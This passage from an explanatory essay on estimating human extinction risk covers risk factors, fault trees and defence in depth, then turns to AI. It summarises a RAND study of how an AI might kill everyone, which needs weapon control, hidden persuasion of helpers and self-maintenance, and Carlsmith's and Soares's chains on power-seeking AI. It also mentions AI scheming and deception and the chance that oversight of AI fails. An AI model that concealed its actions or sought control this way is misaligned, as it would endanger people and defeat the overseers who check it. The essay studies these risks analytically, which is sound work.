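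Both sides of this dispute could be right. Suppose a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing everyone, and a nuclear war followed by a severe pandemic had a 1 in 10,000 chance. The combination would be a hundred times as likely to cause extinction as the war alone, so most of the extinction risk from war might come from such combinations, but that risk would still be tiny. The research on interactions gives good reason to think that separate assessments leave out some of the risk, but much less reason to think that the omitted risk is large.

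### Risk factors

A table of hazards has no obvious place for combinations. Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that Ord deliberately uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event" and not a series of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh describes how misinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, each made worse by AI, could gradually weaken markets, elections and public trust until a modest shock caused an irreversible collapse. This collapse wouldn't fit Ord's definition because it would have no single decisive cause. It would be an existential catastrophe rather than an extinction, unless something else killed the survivors.

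Some causes work through other causes. Ord calls these risk factors, meaning conditions that raise the probability of several hazards at once, and his main example is war between great powers. Clare (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, distinguishes three ways such conflict could lead to an existential catastrophe. Tension could make the powers cooperate less against other dangers or compete recklessly. A war could be catastrophic in itself, or it could combine with another disaster.

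In a table like Ord's, most of this contribution appears in the rows for other causes. If two rival states neglect safety in a race to build advanced AI and lose control of it, the catastrophe belongs in the AI row. If one of them releases an engineered virus during a war, it belongs under engineered pandemics. The estimates may include the danger of war, but the table doesn't show how much of each row's risk depends on it.

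A risk factor can be measured by how much lower the total risk would be without it. In the example of the two worlds, the total is 18.2%, but it would be only 2% if good governance were certain. Bad governance therefore contributes 16.2 percentage points, even though it does not cause extinction directly. A table listing the two hazards at 10% each would not show that one reform could remove almost all of the risk.

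Giving bad governance its own row would count the same risk twice, because its 16.2 points are already spread over the rows for the two hazards. Adding them again would give a total of 34.4%, although the actual risk is still 18.2%. An assessor can list risk factors in a separate table, but should not add them to the hazards.

The assessor also cannot safely add risk factors together. If a route to extinction requires both a great-power war and a global harvest failure, preventing either would block it, so each factor gets full credit for the same risk. With enough such factors, their contributions could add up to more than the total risk.

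Nuclear war is awkward to count because it is both a hazard and a risk factor. *A critique of The Precipice* describes two people arguing over priorities. One would prioritise AI because it is the most likely to cause a catastrophe directly, and the other would prioritise nuclear war because it could come sooner and would leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. The critique criticises Ord for not explaining how to combine such considerations. Part of the answer is to measure both nuclear war's direct risk and its effect on other hazards in percentage points of total risk. An assessor can then combine them in one figure, as long as they compare total risk with and without nuclear war instead of adding up the risks listed for each hazard.

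The probabilities still have to be estimated. For war in general, 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a guess of 0.05% to 2% for the risk that war directly causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The top of that range is forty times the bottom, and the range excludes indirect effects. Ord has suggested that great-power war may contribute at least as much risk as all natural hazards combined. This is a modest claim, since his own estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars add up to only about 0.01%.

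Even a rough figure for the indirect effects could change the total more than the entry for nuclear war does. Doubling that entry, to reflect the tensions Ord has described since the book came out, would add only 0.1 percentage points to the sum of his table. But if the same tensions also raised the entries for AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth each, the sum would rise by a further 1.3 points.

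## Why each cause needs several things to go wrong

A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would still leave about 3 billion alive. To cause extinction, it would also have to leave the world so hostile that none of them could survive. Most hazards would likewise cause extinction only if several things went wrong, so each row in a table like Ord's gives the probability of a chain of events. This is the main reason to expect a low total risk, even though extinction could happen in many ways.

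In logical terms, extinction is a disjunction of conjunctions. Its fault tree has an "and" under each hazard as well as the "or" at the top:

- Humanity dies out if at least one of these chains runs to its end:
  - Nuclear war: a war starts, and soot from burning cities ruins harvests worldwide, and no group of survivors can feed itself.
  - Engineered pandemic: someone releases a pathogen, and it spreads around the world before anyone can contain it, and it kills even isolated communities.
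  - Asteroid impact: a large asteroid hits the Earth, and dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, and every store of food runs out before farming recovers.
  - Some other cause: something harmful begins, and people fail to contain it, and nobody survives it.

Adding hazards to the list can only raise the total risk, but the total may still be small if each hazard must pass through several stages to cause extinction, because each added stage can only lower that hazard's probability. The total therefore depends on how likely a hazard is to pass each stage. Suppose there are ten independent hazards with three stages each. If a hazard has a 10% chance of passing each stage, it has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and the total risk is about 1%. If the chance at each stage is 50%, each hazard has a 12.5% chance of causing extinction, and the total risk is about 74%.

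### Three layers of defence

Harmful events are common, but hardly any could kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), explain this with three layers of defence. The first is prevention. People tend to avoid or discourage whatever harms them, so a dangerous process has to start without much human help or despite these efforts. The second is response. People cooperate to limit damage once it is obvious, so the process has to be too fast or too large for them to contain. The third is resilience. People live all over the planet, some of them out of contact for months at a time and some with several years of stored food.

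A hazard causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it happens, and e is the probability that it kills everyone if it becomes global.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that someone releases an engineered pathogen this century and causes an outbreak, a 25% chance that such an outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and a 2% chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction. In 1,000 versions of the century there would be 200 outbreaks, 50 global catastrophes and one extinction, so p, the probability of extinction from this cause, is 0.1%. Someone who heard only the 20% figure might easily think the risk of extinction was much higher.

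Because the terms multiply, proportional changes matter more than absolute ones. Cutting the chance of an outbreak from 20% to 10% halves the risk of extinction, and so does cutting the last term from 2% to 1%. Cutting the middle term from 25% to 15% lowers the risk by less, from 0.1% to 0.06%.

Hazards also differ in which layer reduces the risk most. If a large asteroid hits, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a global catastrophe is very likely to follow, so the second layer offers almost no protection. The risk from asteroids is low mainly because large ones rarely hit. The second layer matters much more for pandemics, because an outbreak grows in many small steps and people can interrupt it at any of them.

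Their paper classifies five example routes to extinction by how each one would get past the layers:

| Route | How it starts | How it grows | How it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | Malice | Many small steps | People carry it everywhere |
| An asteroid causes an impact winter | Nature | Global from the outset | Crops fail |
| A false alarm sets off a nuclear war and nuclear winter | Accident | One large step | Crops fail |
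| A proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | One large step | Survivors cannot withstand a later disaster |
| An AI improves itself unexpectedly and turns on people | Unforeseen harm | One large step | The AI seeks out survivors |

Nuclear war appears twice, with different first and last stages. The fault tree above is too simple, because many hazards can happen by several routes, each with its own chain. An assessor who multiplied the probabilities along the false-alarm route and entered the result under "nuclear war" would leave out the proxy-war route. Preventing false alarms would not reduce the risk from that route either.

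Overlooking the word "given" in the definitions of g and e can make the risk look much smaller than it is. Suppose that each of the three layers depends on governance as the hazards did in the earlier example, with a 19% chance of failing in the badly governed world and a 1% chance in the well-governed one. Each layer then fails 10% of the time, and multiplying the three 10% chances together gives 0.1%. But a hazard that has got past prevention has probably done so in the badly governed world. Its chance of getting past the response is therefore 18%, and its chance of then getting past the last layer is 19%. Multiplying 10%, 18% and 19% gives the correct figure of 0.34%, more than three times as high.

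So a shared cause has opposite effects at the two levels of the tree. It lowers the total risk from hazards that can each kill everyone alone, and it raises the probability that every step in a chain happens. An assessor who assumes independence throughout therefore overestimates the total for a given set of hazards and underestimates each chain, and the two errors cancel only by chance.

### Reaching the last survivors

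The last stage separates extinction from every disaster in history, and researchers have little evidence about it. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to examine it directly in one study. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led the study and describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to refute it by taking three dangers that people often regard as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and working out how an AI might use each to kill everyone. They did not consider whether an AI would have that goal, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

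The team judged nuclear weapons the least likely to cause extinction. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, and an AI able to launch them all would, in the team's judgment, probably still leave survivors. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

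A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. They might struggle to find one another, since a city of a million would have only 100 survivors. But Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually restore the population, and a pathogen would have to kill about 99.99995% of people to leave fewer than 4,000. Even so, the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed almost everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood the danger.

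Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable.

The team also found four things that an AI would need in all three scenarios:

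- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report, which is more tentative about two of the scenarios than Vermeer's article. The team could not determine whether extinction from pathogens was likely, but could not rule it out. They called geoengineering a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute. They thought extinction was implausible in all three cases unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it.

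The study is good evidence that killing everyone is hard, and that it is very unlikely to happen as a side effect of a war or an outbreak. It is weaker evidence about how probable extinction is. The team put no numbers on the four requirements. Guessing 10% for each and multiplying gives 1 in 10,000, which is probably too low even if the guesses are right, because meeting one requirement can help meet another. An AI that could run power stations and data centres without people, as the fourth requires, would already control many physical systems, which is much of what the second requires. The scenarios also overlap. In an example from the team, reported by The Sociable, a pathogen doesn't need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then destroy the places where people survive.

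The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI in permanent control of the world would have billions of years to cause extinction. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people make weapons on a false pretext. This is a fair criticism of treating the last stage as a single attack on the world as it is now, but it assumes that the AI has already taken permanent control, which is itself a large step and one that RAND did not assess. The chance of reaching the last survivors may be low for an AI that attacks tomorrow and high for one that already governs the planet, so anyone estimating it has to specify which case they are assuming.

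Extinction could also be slow without anyone planning it. The futures researchers Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor describe how in *A Singular Chain of Events* (2009). In their scenario, several events kill a large share of humanity within a few years, and the survivors lose their technology and keep dwindling. Global environmental changes then arrive that the remaining people cannot cope with, and the last human suffocates by the year 3000. In *Are we doomed?* (2009), their introduction to the same journal issue, they accept that killing the last of humanity would be difficult, but think that risks might combine in unlikely ways to do it.

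Any scenario this detailed is very improbable. That is weak evidence about extinction as a whole, because countless other chains could end the same way, and an assessor would have to add up all their probabilities. The long delay between the first disaster and extinction is a separate problem, because an estimate of extinction by 2100 would leave this chain out even if the first disaster happened next year.

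### AI as a chain of premises

Researchers broadly agree that several things would have to go wrong before an asteroid or a pandemic killed everyone. They disagree about AI. Some describe catastrophe as the result of several things going wrong, while others describe survival as the result of several things going right. People who use these two descriptions tend to give very different probabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) listed estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had put it at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean a loss of human control.

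The best-known chain is from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. "Power-seeking" here means that AI systems gain and keep power in ways their makers did not intend. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, went through the same premises:

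| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that looks attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
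| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises were about twice as likely to all be true as Carlsmith did. But given those three, Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe at about 25%, while the superforecasters' figures imply 0.5%, a fiftyfold gap. Neither total is an estimate of extinction, since people might be disempowered but survive.

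A year later, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk had risen to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

Both columns are out of date, because the first two premises need little defence today. Developers sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and AI has overtaken the best people in parts of mathematics and programming. Vermeer adds that developers have observed AI capable of scheming and deception. If the first two premises are certain and the other four figures stay the same, Carlsmith's product rises to 9.9% and the superforecasters' to 0.3%. So progress in AI has not settled the dispute, which was always mostly about whether people would notice and correct dangerous systems in time.

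The other four figures might change, though. Both columns are for a world where capable AI arrives at some point before 2070. If it arrives early, people will have had less time to learn how to make it safe, which would raise the later figures. But early experience with weaker agents could help people correct their mistakes, which would lower those figures.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks chains like Carlsmith's are a bad way to estimate anything. He named the error in a 2016 Facebook post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which a forum later republished. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Trump had passed four stages when Yudkowsky wrote the post. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance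 of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky finds three errors in such forecasts. The first is failing to update after each stage. Trump's success in the first four stages was strong evidence that Silver had misjudged the voters, so Trump's chances at the last two should have been far above 50%. Forecasters find this hard because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it. The second error is treating a stage as necessary when the event could happen without it. The third is that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% will give a ten-stage event at most an 11% chance, however likely it is. For the event to reach even 50%, the average stage needs to be about 93% likely. A sceptic can therefore make any event look improbable by listing more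 stages.

The post also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work by multiplying the probabilities of about 30 stages. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and several readers sided with him. One complained that the name doesn't distinguish breaking an event into stages from making mistakes while doing so, and that Yudkowsky had not shown which mistakes Kaufman had made. Another recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, routinely multiplied the probabilities of stages.

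A third reader partly defended Yudkowsky, pointing out that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the most likely reason would be that cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also make scientists more likely to find a way to revive people. To estimate the later probabilities correctly, Kaufman would have had to imagine that world at each of about 30 stages.

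The critics are right that the probability of a chain is the product of its stages, as long as each stage's probability is conditional on the ones before. Yudkowsky adds a reason to expect errors that make the product too small. The superforecasters' answers fit this. Their figures for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but they estimated 1% when they judged the whole chain at once. This is suggestive at best, because combining medians can mislead here, as it can in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey.

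In the comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith conceded that the worry was real but argued that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. The report includes an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and also in negative form, so readers can see whether their answers change. For catastrophes that did not fit the six premises, Carlsmith would have added "maybe" a percentage point or two. A critic in the same discussion replied that an estimate of 5% still meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence".

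The reverse of this fallacy can weaken the argument that extinction is disjunctive. Someone who never puts a hazard below 1% can list a hundred independent hazards and reach a total of 63%. If the true figure for each were 0.01%, the total would be only 1%. When people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, a long list of causes can make extinction look likely, just as a long list of stages can make it look unlikely.

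### Survival as the chain

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The following year Soares turned the chain round. Posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he argued that catastrophe is the default and that survival needs many things to go right. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of task.)

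The requirements for avoiding ruin from AI fall into three groups. First, at least one leading developer must have a plan for using AI that keeps the world safe, with enough time to carry it out and no government obstructing it. Second, researchers must foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. Third, the developer's staff must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure while keeping the technology from leaking. Soares put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, without counting deliberate misuse.

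Soares saw that this invites Yudkowsky's objection in reverse, since anyone can make survival look unlikely by listing more requirements. He replied that the requirements depend on one another, mainly through how competent humanity is. A world that solves one of these problems can probably solve others, so a longer list cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that humanity is competent. Soares thought that chance was small, and cited the American government's early response to COVID-19, when it banned private testing.

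A numerical example shows how much this concession matters. Suppose there are 20 requirements and a 10% chance that humanity is competent. A competent humanity meets each requirement with probability 98%, and an incompetent one with probability 50%. The overall chance of meeting any single requirement is then 54.8%. Treating the requirements as independent gives a survival chance of about 6 in a million. The correct answer is 6.7%, nearly all of it from the case where humanity is competent. Adding another 20 requirements would lower it only to 4.5%. So the length of Soares's list has little effect on the survival chance, and the pessimism depends on a judgement about competence that the list cannot support.

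Soares's argument also leaves out a premise. In a comment, titotal objected that it treats a rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without listing this as a step. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, answered that human intelligence is far from the limit of what is possible, and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human play at Go after about three days of playing against itself. Bensinger did not claim that this proved the case, and RAND's findings suggest why it doesn't. A Go program only has to choose moves, but to kill everyone, an AI would also need factories, helpers and a way to reach isolated survivors.

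The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related criticism of Carlsmith's chain in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that asking how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe before a certain date may lead to underestimates of the risk. He would rather ask how likely they are to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that reaches 2070 unharmed but still in danger counts as a success under the first question but not the second. The first question is the relevant one for the total risk this century, although it leaves out the danger that remains afterwards.

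### When every safeguard has to fail

A chain to catastrophe need not give a low number. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), describe doom as a conjunction, as Carlsmith did, but use the description to argue that the risk is substantial. They ask how humanity might survive and find four main "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
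- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Any one of these safeguards is enough for humanity to survive, so doom requires all four to fail. The chance of doom is the product of their failure probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have already failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the chance of doom is 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is 66%. Someone who trusts alignment most, and gives the four safeguards a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working in the order above, gets a 21.6% chance of doom.

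Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "at least 5%", because accepting the most optimistic figures would require so much confidence. For example, if there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will one day exist, keeping the risk below 5% requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work. They think each story faces serious difficulties. A ban would need the agreement of rival countries that all want the benefits of AI. Powerful systems might compete with people for resources. Oversight would have to hold for thousands of years, the period they consider, and could fail in any one of them. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing at some point in a thousand years.

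The paper's figures are not directly comparable with estimates for this century, because they cover a long period and because "doom" in the paper includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as well as extinction.

Cappelen and colleagues may also have left out some survival stories, which would make their estimates too high. They mention several more possibilities, such as a lasting stalemate between hostile AI systems, but treat most of them as special cases of the four. For extinction in the strict sense, RAND's work suggests a fifth story, in which an AI tries to kill everyone but fails because some people are out of reach. If that story had a 50% chance of coming true after the other four had failed, the 6.25% estimate would fall to 3.1%.

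The technical plateau, by contrast, looks weaker as a safeguard than when the paper was written. The paper mentions arguments that larger language models would not learn to plan and that developers would run short of human data, but progress has continued. If the technical plateau is certain to fail and the other three safeguards each still have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%.

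### The same number from both descriptions

Carlsmith's chain leads to catastrophe and Soares's to survival, but the two kinds of chain are compatible. Catastrophe and survival are the only outcomes, so their probabilities add up to 100%, and a correct calculation of either gives the other.

Imagine 1,000 possible futures. In 800 of them, someone builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. In 480 of those, researchers find a way to make it safe, and in 336 of those, developers use it. Catastrophe happens in the 320 futures where researchers find no solution and the 144 where developers don't use the one they have, for a total of 464.

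An analyst who calculates the chance of catastrophe multiplies the 80% chance that someone builds the AI by the 58% chance that the safeguards then fail, and gets 46.4%. An analyst who calculates the chance of survival multiplies the 60% chance of a solution by the 70% chance that developers use it, and finds that humanity survives in 42%, or 336, of the 800 dangerous futures. Adding the 200 futures without such AI gives 536 survivals out of 1,000, or 53.6%, which leaves the same 46.4% chance of catastrophe.

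The two analysts would disagree if each left something out. If the first considered only technical failure and forgot that developers might ignore a solution, they would estimate the risk at 32%. If the second forgot the 200 futures in which nobody builds the AI, they would estimate it at 66.4%. People who write out one chain to an outcome, whether catastrophe or survival, tend to miss other routes to that outcome. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two to allow for missed routes to catastrophe. Soares allows for missed routes to survival by admitting that the whole model might be wrong.

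Treating dependent steps as independent widens the gap further. Suppose developers would be careful enough to use a solution in 70% of the dangerous futures that have one, but in only 20% of those that don't, because careful developers are also better at finding solutions. They would then be careful enough in 50% of all 800 dangerous futures. An analyst who multiplied 60% by this 50%, instead of by 70%, would count 240 survivals instead of 336 and put the risk at 56%. The same mistake in a chain to catastrophe makes the risk estimate too low, as it did with the three layers of defence. When each step makes the next more likely, assuming independence underestimates the probability of whichever outcome the analyst wrote as a chain.

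A forecaster can use this as a check by estimating the chance of catastrophe from one chain and the chance of survival from another. If the two do not add up to 100%, at least one chain omits a route or includes a probability that isn't conditioned on the earlier steps.

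## Causes that nobody has listed

A list of hazards is complete only if it has an entry for "some other cause". Bostrom called his "something unforeseen" and wrote that it would be foolish to feel sure that people had already thought of every significant risk. The entry did not cover hazards he had considered and left out as too unlikely, among them supernovae, supervolcanoes and a gradual loss of fertility. Lists can also go wrong by leaving out a hazard judged too unlikely. In Ord's table, eighteen years later, supervolcanoes rank far above asteroids and exploding stars.

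Hardly anyone has estimated the risk from unlisted causes. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) found two estimates for the next hundred years. In a 2015 report, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord gave unforeseen human-made risks a 1 in 30 chance, 33 times as high. Both estimates still put unknown risks near the top. Pamlin and Armstrong ranked them above everything else they estimated except possibly AI, and Ord ranked them level with engineered pandemics.

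In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord said he didn't go lower than 1 in 30 because so many of the gravest risks were discovered so recently. People 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to name the risks that worry researchers now, and those who tried to predict the main risks of the coming century did not do very well. Ord found it harder to explain why the figure isn't higher. He agreed that a hundred years is a fairly short time, and he thought there was a decent chance that people would start to bring all the risks down in that time. Wiblin suggested that the list already covers computers, biology and physics, so there may not be much left to add. These reasons support a figure that is neither tiny nor dominant, but they don't favour 1 in 30 over, say, 1 in 100.

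### A limit on natural causes

Humanity's long survival limits the catch-all for natural hazards, because an unlisted natural cause would have threatened early humans too.

Suppose natural causes together have a probability m of killing everyone in any given year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − m, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is:

(1 − m)^T

When m is small, this is almost exactly e^(−mT), which falls to 10% when mT reaches 2.3. If the yearly risk were higher than 2.3/T, a record as long as humanity's would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of happening. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply this to several possible starting points:

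| Start of the record | Length in years | Limit per year | Limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| *Homo sapiens* fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,550 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

The last column uses the same formula with T = 100. At an annual risk of 1 in 870,000, the chance of surviving a century is 99.9885%, which leaves a risk of 0.0115%, or 1 in 8,700.

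The 10% is the chance of such a long record if the risk were that high, not the chance that the risk is that high. Calculating the second from the first requires a prior judgement about which rates are plausible. A reader who wants near certainty can use a one-in-a-million standard instead of one in ten, which makes each limit on the risk six times as high.

The bottom row is also too optimistic for a single species, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does. *Homo habilis* died out after about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* after more than 1.7 million. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is well below the limit for *Homo sapiens* but above the limit for the genus. The top row is therefore safer to use for a single species. Even at its limit of 1 in 870 per century, all natural causes together,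 listed and unlisted, would be 29 times less likely to cause extinction than Ord's unforeseen technologies are to cause an existential catastrophe.

By one recent estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years. If each one killed everyone, the yearly risk of extinction would be about five times the 1 in 87,000 limit. At that rate *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen, so either the estimate is too high or people usually survive. Ord takes the second view. He puts the chance of such an eruption at about 1 in 200 per century, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 1 in 10,000 per century.

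### Whether the survivors were just lucky

Bostrom warned in 2002 against taking too much comfort from humanity's survival so far. If natural disasters were frequent on thousands of inhabited planets and most of the populations died out, the few that lasted long enough to study fossils would find an unbroken record of survival and wrongly conclude that they were safe. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect, because only the survivors are there to examine the record.

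Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that survivors on dangerous planets should usually see a short history of survival. Suppose natural causes kill a species after 1,000 years on average, while science takes a million years on average to appear but could, by luck, appear at any time. Nearly every species dies out first, and the rare ones that develop science do so after about 1,000 years on average, because the slower ones are already extinct. Human scientists look back on at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if the risk were that high. Allowing for this kind of luck raises the upper limit on natural extinction risk for *Homo sapiens* from 1 in 87,000 a year to at most about 1 in 53,000.

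The reply fails if science cannot appear early. If every species needs exactly 195,000 years to develop it, all scientists will see a record at least that long, and the first 195,000 years are no evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because the timing of human development has varied widely. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

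This is decent evidence about art and tools but weaker evidence about science, which probably needed farming first. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, as the last glacial period ended, so science may not have been able to arise as early as the tools suggest. Stronger support comes from records that depend little on whether people exist to read them. The extinction rates of other mammals are below the upper limit for *Homo sapiens*, and even a generous count of 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years is only about one every 30 million years. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some theories of observer selection, if true, would create problems for his book. But given the evidence from other species, observer selection would have to make the estimate for humanity in particular very wrong for natural extinction to be likely this century.

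### Whether modern life has raised the natural risk

The formula also assumes that the risk is no higher now than it was on average in the past. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, accepts that the hazards have probably stayed much the same, since it would be an odd coincidence if asteroids became more frequent just as civilisation arose. But the population they would hit has changed, and now relies on power grids and global trade. A catastrophe depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are, and people affect all three.

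Baum's objection is strongest for the collapse of civilisation. His rule of thumb puts the yearly probability of an event that has never happened at about 1 in 3n, where n is the number of years without it. For human extinction over 200,000 years, this gives 1 in 600,000. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so the same rule gives its collapse a yearly probability of 1 in 30,000, which is twenty times as high. Even the higher figure assumes that Bronze Age cities are a fair guide to modern ones, which Baum doubts.

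The objection is weaker for extinction, and Ord argues that people have become harder to wipe out. *Homo sapiens* lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of its 200,000 years, so a disaster on one continent could have reached everyone. People now live on many continents and grow many more kinds of crop.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had offered a partial answer three years before Baum's paper. Anyone who claims that modern conditions have made a natural hazard dangerous can calculate how much those conditions must have raised the risk. If someone puts the risk of extinction from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year, travel and crowding must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 on the loosest limit, and by at least 870 on the tightest. This doesn't refute the claim, but the claimant has to explain an increase that large. Most of the risk would then come from human activity, which is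 why Ord doesn't count even "natural" pandemics as natural.

### Technology has no such record

Baum applies his rule to the 77 years between the first atomic bomb, in 1945, and his paper, and gets about 0.4% a year, more than 2,000 times his figure for natural extinction. The result is high because the record is short, and it doesn't mean nuclear weapons are that likely to kill everyone. A record of 77 years is too short to rule the possibility out, and a technology that nobody has invented has no record at all. Any reassurance about nuclear weapons has to come from other evidence, such as studies of what a nuclear war would do.

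Humanity's long survival offers a little indirect reassurance about new dangers. People may have survived droughts and ice ages partly because they are adaptable, which would also make them harder to kill with a new weapon. But they may have survived mainly because large asteroids rarely hit, in which case their survival is no guide to dangers they create themselves.

Rough figures suggest how far the extinction risk from technology could exceed the limit on natural risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. Supposing that only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times their loosest limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses a model based on documented close calls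 to estimate a yearly hazard of 0.1% to 1% for civilisations that keep nuclear weapons on high alert. This is the hazard to a civilisation's survival, and a civilisation is much easier to destroy than a species.

### What earlier lists missed

The main evidence about unlisted technologies is that earlier lists would have left out most of today's entries. Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 for the risks of the next hundred years, in a passage that Dickens quotes. They would have missed nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. They would also have missed engineered pathogens and AI, since genetic engineering dates from the 1960s and serious discussion of AI from the 1950s. The dates for a wider set of hazards show both additions and retreats:

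| Hazard | When scientists took it up | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Warming from carbon dioxide | Idea from 1896, widely recognised as a risk in the 1980s | Newer research made the most extreme warming less likely |
| A bomb igniting the atmosphere | 1940s | Physicists ruled it out |
| Asteroid impact | 1960 for craters, 1980 for mass extinction | Astronomers tracked nearly all the largest asteroids |
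| Nuclear winter | 1982–83 | Modellers still disagree about the amount of soot |
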